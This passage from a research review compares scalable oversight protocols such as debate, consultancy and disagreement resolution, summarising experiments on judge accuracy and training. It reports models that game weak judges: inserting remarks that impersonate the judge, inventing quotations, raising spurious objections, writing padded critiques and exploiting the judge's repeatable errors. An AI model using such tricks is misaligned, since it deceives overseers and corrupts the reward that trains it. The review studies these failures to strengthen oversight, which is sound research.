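GPT-4o nearly always switched its answer, whether it was right or wrong, so its agreement is almost no evidence of whether an answer is correct. Kimi was much more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. A developer could measure these rates on questions with known answers before relying on a pair of models to settle disputes.

The paper also proves that cooperation beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the models are well calibrated, but the theorem doesn't cover these models, so the only evidence for the method is the experiment. The paper measures calibration by β, the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and whether its answer was right. The proof shows that both models reach the right answer at least 1 − 8β of the time, which is above 50% only if β is below 0.0625. The researchers converted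 the models' stated confidence into 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so even a model that was confident and right every time would score exactly 0.0625. The lowest score they measured was 0.068.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* assumes honest models and calls debate and disagreement resolution "similarly vulnerable" to dishonest ones. Disagreement resolution seems more vulnerable, because the honest model can give in. In a debate it has to keep arguing for the right answer, so the judge at least hears the objection. A dishonest partner that never changed its answer would probably persuade GPT-4o in the first turn most of the time, and the judge would then see two models in agreement.

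The researchers instructed one model to seek agreement rather than the truth. Accuracy on GPQA was then 85 or 86 right out of 126, compared with 85 without the instruction. But that model wasn't trying to protect a false answer, so this was not a test of deception.

### Too little room or no need

A protocol's gain can shrink for two reasons as the judge gets stronger. The judge may already be so accurate that there is little left to gain (a ceiling effect), or it may already do on its own what the protocol would have done for it (substitution). Both reduce the gain in percentage points, but substitution should also reduce the share of errors the protocol removes.

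In the debates on unfamiliar science run by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 gained about a third as many percentage points of accuracy as human judges did, but debate removed 37% of its errors, compared with 28% of theirs. Measured in log-odds, people gained slightly more (0.66 against 0.52). GPT-5.2's smaller gain in points could be entirely a ceiling effect. But GPT-5.2 was an exception among the commercial models, so this comparison doesn't show that strong judges gain as much as weak ones.

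The programming debates of Elasky and colleagues look more like substitution. Macro-F1 cannot exceed 1, so the last column gives the share of the remaining gap to 1 that debate closed.

| Judge's prompt | Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy | Share of distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points | 46% |
| Original | Qwen3.5-122B | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points | 16% |
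| Simpler | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points | 32% |
| Simpler | Qwen3.5-122B | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

With both prompts, the stronger judge gained fewer points than the weaker one. The difference was 10.7 points with the original prompt and 5.4 with the simpler one, and chance wouldn't easily explain either. The stronger judge also closed a smaller share of the distance to perfect accuracy with both prompts, so that ceiling can't account for the pattern.

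There may be a lower ceiling, however, because judges in debate never did much better than the critic, whatever the judges' size or prompt. Consultancy scores rose with the stronger judge, because it found more of the faults without being told about them. The gain therefore shrinks both because the critic limits debate scores and because a stronger judge finds some of the faults the critic would otherwise have pointed out.

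Testing the larger judge with a better critic would help show whether a weak critic had limited its gain from debate or whether it had little need for a critic. If the critic was the limit, the judge would gain much more from debate with the better one.

Even so, the critic helped the larger judge. Adding the critic's opening to the bare answer raised the larger judge's macro-F1 by 4.6 points with the original prompt and 5.7 with the simpler one, and both gains were significant. A copy of the model told to criticise a program evidently found some things that a copy told to judge it missed.

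Disagreement resolution has its own, lower maximum accuracy, set by how often the two models agree on the truth. In both experiments, accuracy under the new protocol hardly depended on the judge. But the Qwen judges that gained from debate had nearly always checked the program themselves, whereas the judge in disagreement resolution almost never rejected an answer the two models agreed on, even though more than a third of those answers were wrong.

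### Which shape fits best

On their own, the five pairings of Elasky and colleagues can't isolate the effect of judge strength, because the debaters changed along with the judge. The rerun with the larger Qwen judge adds a fourth judge for the programming problems.

| Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Debaters | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | Qwen3.5-35B | −0.2 points |
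| gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | gpt-oss-120B | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | Qwen3.5-122B | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73.7% | Qwen3.5-122B | +3.3 points |

The gain rises and then falls as judges get stronger, as predicted by the view that protocol and judge depend on each other. But only the last step, from the smaller to the larger Qwen judge, changes the judge alone. The rise could come from better critics, since the two judges that gained nothing also had critics no better than themselves. The puzzles don't fit on the same scale, because judges that could solve few of them still gained 14 points or more. A weak solver can still check an answer, so the number of problems a judge solves is a poor guide to its place on the curve.

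Of the shapes proposed for visible tasks, the hump, in which gains grow and then shrink as judges get stronger, still fits best. The larger Qwen judge gained less from the better protocol than the smaller one, which counts against both a roughly constant gain above some threshold and a gain that never shrinks as judges get stronger. The hump fits both Qwen results and those for Kenton and colleagues' four judges, but nobody placed the judges on the curve before seeing the results. The evidence for the rising side is also limited to one result with a p-value of 0.037 and a set of pairings in which the debaters changed along with the judges.

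The hump also doesn't describe disagreement resolution, which helped the weaker of the two main judges most. That makes sense, because accepting an answer the models already agree on takes no skill. The weakest judges can gain a great deal from such a format if the models are honest and usually right.

There is better evidence that protocol gains fall among stronger judges than that they rise among weaker ones, but in both debate experiments that show the fall, the strongest judge was a copy of the debaters. The rise matters more for scalable oversight, which is meant for much weaker judges, but it is the part these experiments have measured least well.

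## Whether accuracy in a test predicts what happens in training

Almost all the gains described so far come from tests in which the model stayed the same while a judge marked its work. Scalable oversight is meant for training, where developers would use the judge's verdicts as a reward and the model would change to earn better ones. A protocol or judge that is more accurate in a test can lose that advantage once training starts.

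### Random mistakes and repeatable ones

Suppose two judges, X and Y, both approve every right answer. X also approves a random 20% of wrong answers. Y approves only the wrong answers that claim the question contains a misprint, which make up 10% of wrong answers. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, X is right 90% of the time and Y 95%.

If a model is trained against X, a wrong answer earns the reward one time in five whatever the model writes, so right answers earn more reward. If it is trained against Y, the model can learn to mention a misprint every time. Y then approves every answer, and its accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong answers falls to 50%.

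A test measures how often the judge errs on the answers a model gives today. Training depends more on whether those errors follow a pattern that the model can learn to exploit, as the models that learned to mislead people did. A stronger judge might help by having fewer such patterns, and a protocol with an opponent might help because the opponent has a reason to point out when the model is exploiting one. But the opponent also learns from the judge's verdicts and can find patterns of its own to exploit.

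The goal also changes in training. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) argues that what finally matters is the trained proposer's accuracy, not necessarily the judge's.

### Persuasion as a stand-in for training

Training is expensive, so researchers first made debaters more persuasive by other means and measured the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy rose with persuasiveness in debate but fell with it in consultancy.

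Part of the fall in accuracy under consultancy is arithmetic. Suppose the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, and the judge sides with the consultant on a share w of questions. Once w passes 50%, the judge must be accepting some wrong answers, and its accuracy can't exceed 150% − w. The maximum is 90% when w is 60%, and 50% when the consultant always wins. In a debate between two copies of a model, each copy wins half the time however persuasive the model is, so persuasiveness doesn't lower the maximum accuracy.

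Kenton and colleagues tried the same thing in 2024 with five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-four selection, who each made a single opening statement. On the hidden-text tasks, more persuasive debaters again led to more accurate verdicts from a Gemini 1.5 Pro judge. On the tasks without hidden text, the debaters were closer in strength and accuracy hardly changed. Every debater did better when it argued for the right answer, but unlike in Khan and colleagues' experiment, this advantage didn't clearly grow as the debaters improved. Kenton and colleagues call the overall effect on accuracy relatively small.

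In 2025 experiments reported in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, researchers evolved debating strategies over 15 generations, keeping those that won. Judge accuracy rose on a separate test set, but the researchers call this fairly weak evidence that debate between perfect players would reveal the truth.

These results support the protocol where the text is hidden but give little support for it elsewhere. The experiments also apply much less optimisation pressure than training does, because choosing the best of 16 arguments can only select arguments the model already writes occasionally.

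### Debaters trained by self-play

According to Arnesen, Rein and Michael, the first attempt to train debaters, reported in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, produced no significant increase in accuracy. Their own experiment, reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), produced a significant one. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate QuALITY's hard questions with the story hidden from the judge. The model first learned from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then debated copies of itself in two rounds of simultaneous speeches.

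At each turn, the researchers sampled two speeches for the side in training, played the debate out from both, and scored each speech by the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. They then trained the model to favour the speech with the higher score. They did this twice, adding 7,512 pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions each time. The debaters received no information about which answer was right. The researchers trained consultants in the same way, without an opponent.

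| Measure | Debaters | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate before and after self-play | 31% → 67% against other versions | 36% → 50% of verdicts |
| Judge accuracy | Up 4 points | No clear trend |
| Words quoted from the story | Up 96% | Down 70% (barely significant) |
| Agreement between win rates with the training judge and with an untrained GPT-4o (correlation) | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The last row is the most relevant to training. What the debaters learned also worked on a judge they had not trained with. Much of what the consultants learned seems to have worked only on the judge used in their training, which suggests that they exploited repeatable mistakes like judge Y's. The trained consultants also became repetitive, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in the first.

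The ceiling on accuracy doesn't explain why the consultants failed to help, because they won only half of the verdicts even after training. The researchers had calibrated their judge beforehand to make it harder to fool. An untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge had sided with the consultant 72% of the time before any consultant training. Julian Michael said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the judge in the earlier consultancy results was even easier to fool. So some of the harm that persuasive consultants did in those results came from a weak judge. A better judge removed that harm but didn't make training consultants useful.

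Averaged over all stages of training, judges were 68% accurate with single consultancy, 75% with double consultancy and 77% with debate. Accuracy rose with training only in debate, so a developer who looked only at the averages might underestimate its advantage over double consultancy. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the consultants were trained to win single consultancies and never practised the double kind.

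The 4-point rise is small, although its reported p-value is below 10⁻⁶. The test had 433 questions, and the difference between two independent sets of 433 verdicts would have a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so the low p-value presumably depends on repeated measurements of the same questions. One-round debates, in which neither side can reply to the other, were still as accurate as two-round ones.

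### When the model chooses its own answer

A model in training would normally choose its own answer, as in open consultancy and open debate. For these formats, Kenton and colleagues reused their existing debates and consultancies instead of running new sessions. They kept only the cases in which the assigned answer was the one Gemini 1.5 Pro would have given.

In open consultancy, the judge believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge followed the model's choice less often, so it was somewhat less accurate when that choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. On the hidden-text tasks, open consultancy was more accurate overall than open debate because the model had chosen the right answer on 88% of the questions.

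The sizes of these effects appear only in charts, so the approval rates in the example below are invented. The example also uses one real figure, the 84% of visible-text questions on which the model chose correctly.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves a right answer | 90% | 80% |
| Judge approves a wrong answer | 90% | 40% |
| Judge accuracy, if the model is right 84% of the time | 77% | 77% |
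| Judge accuracy, if the model is right 95% of the time | 86% | 79% |
| Extra reward for a right answer | 0 points | 40 points |

In the first case, the protocols score the same on a test of accuracy. But a model trained with open consultancy earns the same reward for a wrong answer as for a right one, so training gives it no incentive to answer correctly. As the model improves, the accuracy test increasingly favours open consultancy, even though this problem remains. Open debate also has a drawback here, because the judge withholds the reward from twice as many right answers.

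### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues raise this objection to judge accuracy by imagining a judge who always trusts the model. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one over 90% of the time, so a judge who always trusted it would also have been right over 90% of the time.

The agent score difference is ln p₁ − ln p₀, where p₁ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model argues for it, and p₀ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model argues for the false answer.

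If we treat the approval rates in the table above as probabilities, open consultancy scores ln 0.9 − ln 0.9 = 0 and open debate scores ln 0.8 − ln 0.4 = 0.69. The measure's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on how often today's models are truthful. In a debate with simultaneous turns between identical debaters, both runs give the judge the same transcript, so p₀ is 1 − p₁ and the measure is the judge's log-odds on the true answer.

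For their experiment, the researchers replaced the logarithms with a Brier-type score to avoid infinite values. Their formula then simplifies to 2(p₁ − p₀), with a maximum of 2. They used 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The debaters and consultants were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and the Claude models sometimes had a calculator.

| Protocol | Score | Implied p₁ − p₀ |
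|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |

Debate did best, but only slightly better than a judge working alone. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, and the researchers suggest that the judge's questions gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. The number and order of turns made no significant difference.

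The objection to accuracy doesn't apply if the experimenters assign the sides at random. The judge's average probability on the right answer is then ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀), which ranks protocols in the same order as this score. So although the assigned consultancies in most earlier studies were a weak baseline, accuracy didn't misrank them. The two measures can rank protocols differently when the model chooses its own side, as it would in real training.

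The agent score difference is still measured on fixed models. A prompted model imitates a liar, and a trained one may lie in ways no prompt brings out. The measure is also an average, but a single piece of sabotaged code could do serious damage. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at a protocol's worst scores.

### Reinforcement learning against a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most direct test of this question so far. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the model started slightly below that but soon surpassed it.

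In the baseline, the judge read the model's solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. In the debate version, a second copy of the model wrote a critique before the judge voted, and its reward was the share of unfavourable votes. With six favourable votes out of eight, the proposer got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

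| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

At the best point of each run, accuracy was 2 points higher with the critic, and the gap widened afterwards. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less, whereas with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the 2 points because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

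The baseline model had found a trick similar to the misprint one. It inserted remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The researchers repeated the experiment with a fifth of the problems and concluded that learning to convince the judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. The model can exploit the same flaw in the judge on every question, but each mathematical technique helps with only a few.

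Other plausible protocol changes failed under training. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led the model to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. Making the model write short numbered steps, which should be easier to check, lowered its peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster afterwards.

The same researchers came closest to comparing protocol and judge strength during training when they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. This judge lasted longest when the proposer could rebut the critic, and it lasted longer with a critique alone than with neither. With the rebuttal, the model reached nearly the same accuracy as it had with the normal judge and a critique, so the extra turn made up for much of the loss in the judge. However, the transcripts showed that with a critique alone, the critic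 invented quotations and the judge often believed them.

Debate training also needed a word limit on the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that, without such restrictions, critics trained through debate will exploit the judge by default. They suggest that the critic could have more room if a less restrictive protocol kept it in check, or if the judge were strong enough not to be exploited.

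A further run suggests that the judge may also have held the critic back. The researchers froze the proposer and rewarded the critic based on the true answers. The critic learned to tell whether a solution was right reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the truth. The researchers think the judge may have been too hard to persuade or too erratic to reward the critic consistently.

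Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained debaters on mathematics with a similar design but got a less encouraging result. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They suspect that the starting model was already too good at the problems, which led Wells, Velja and colleagues to handicap it by cutting its reasoning to 768 tokens. They may be right, but the word limits could also account for some of the difference.

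Elasky and colleagues have not tested their gains on programs and puzzles under this kind of pressure. In a reply to a reader, they agreed that their format isn't adversarial and said they want to test debate under optimisation, though it might be expensive.
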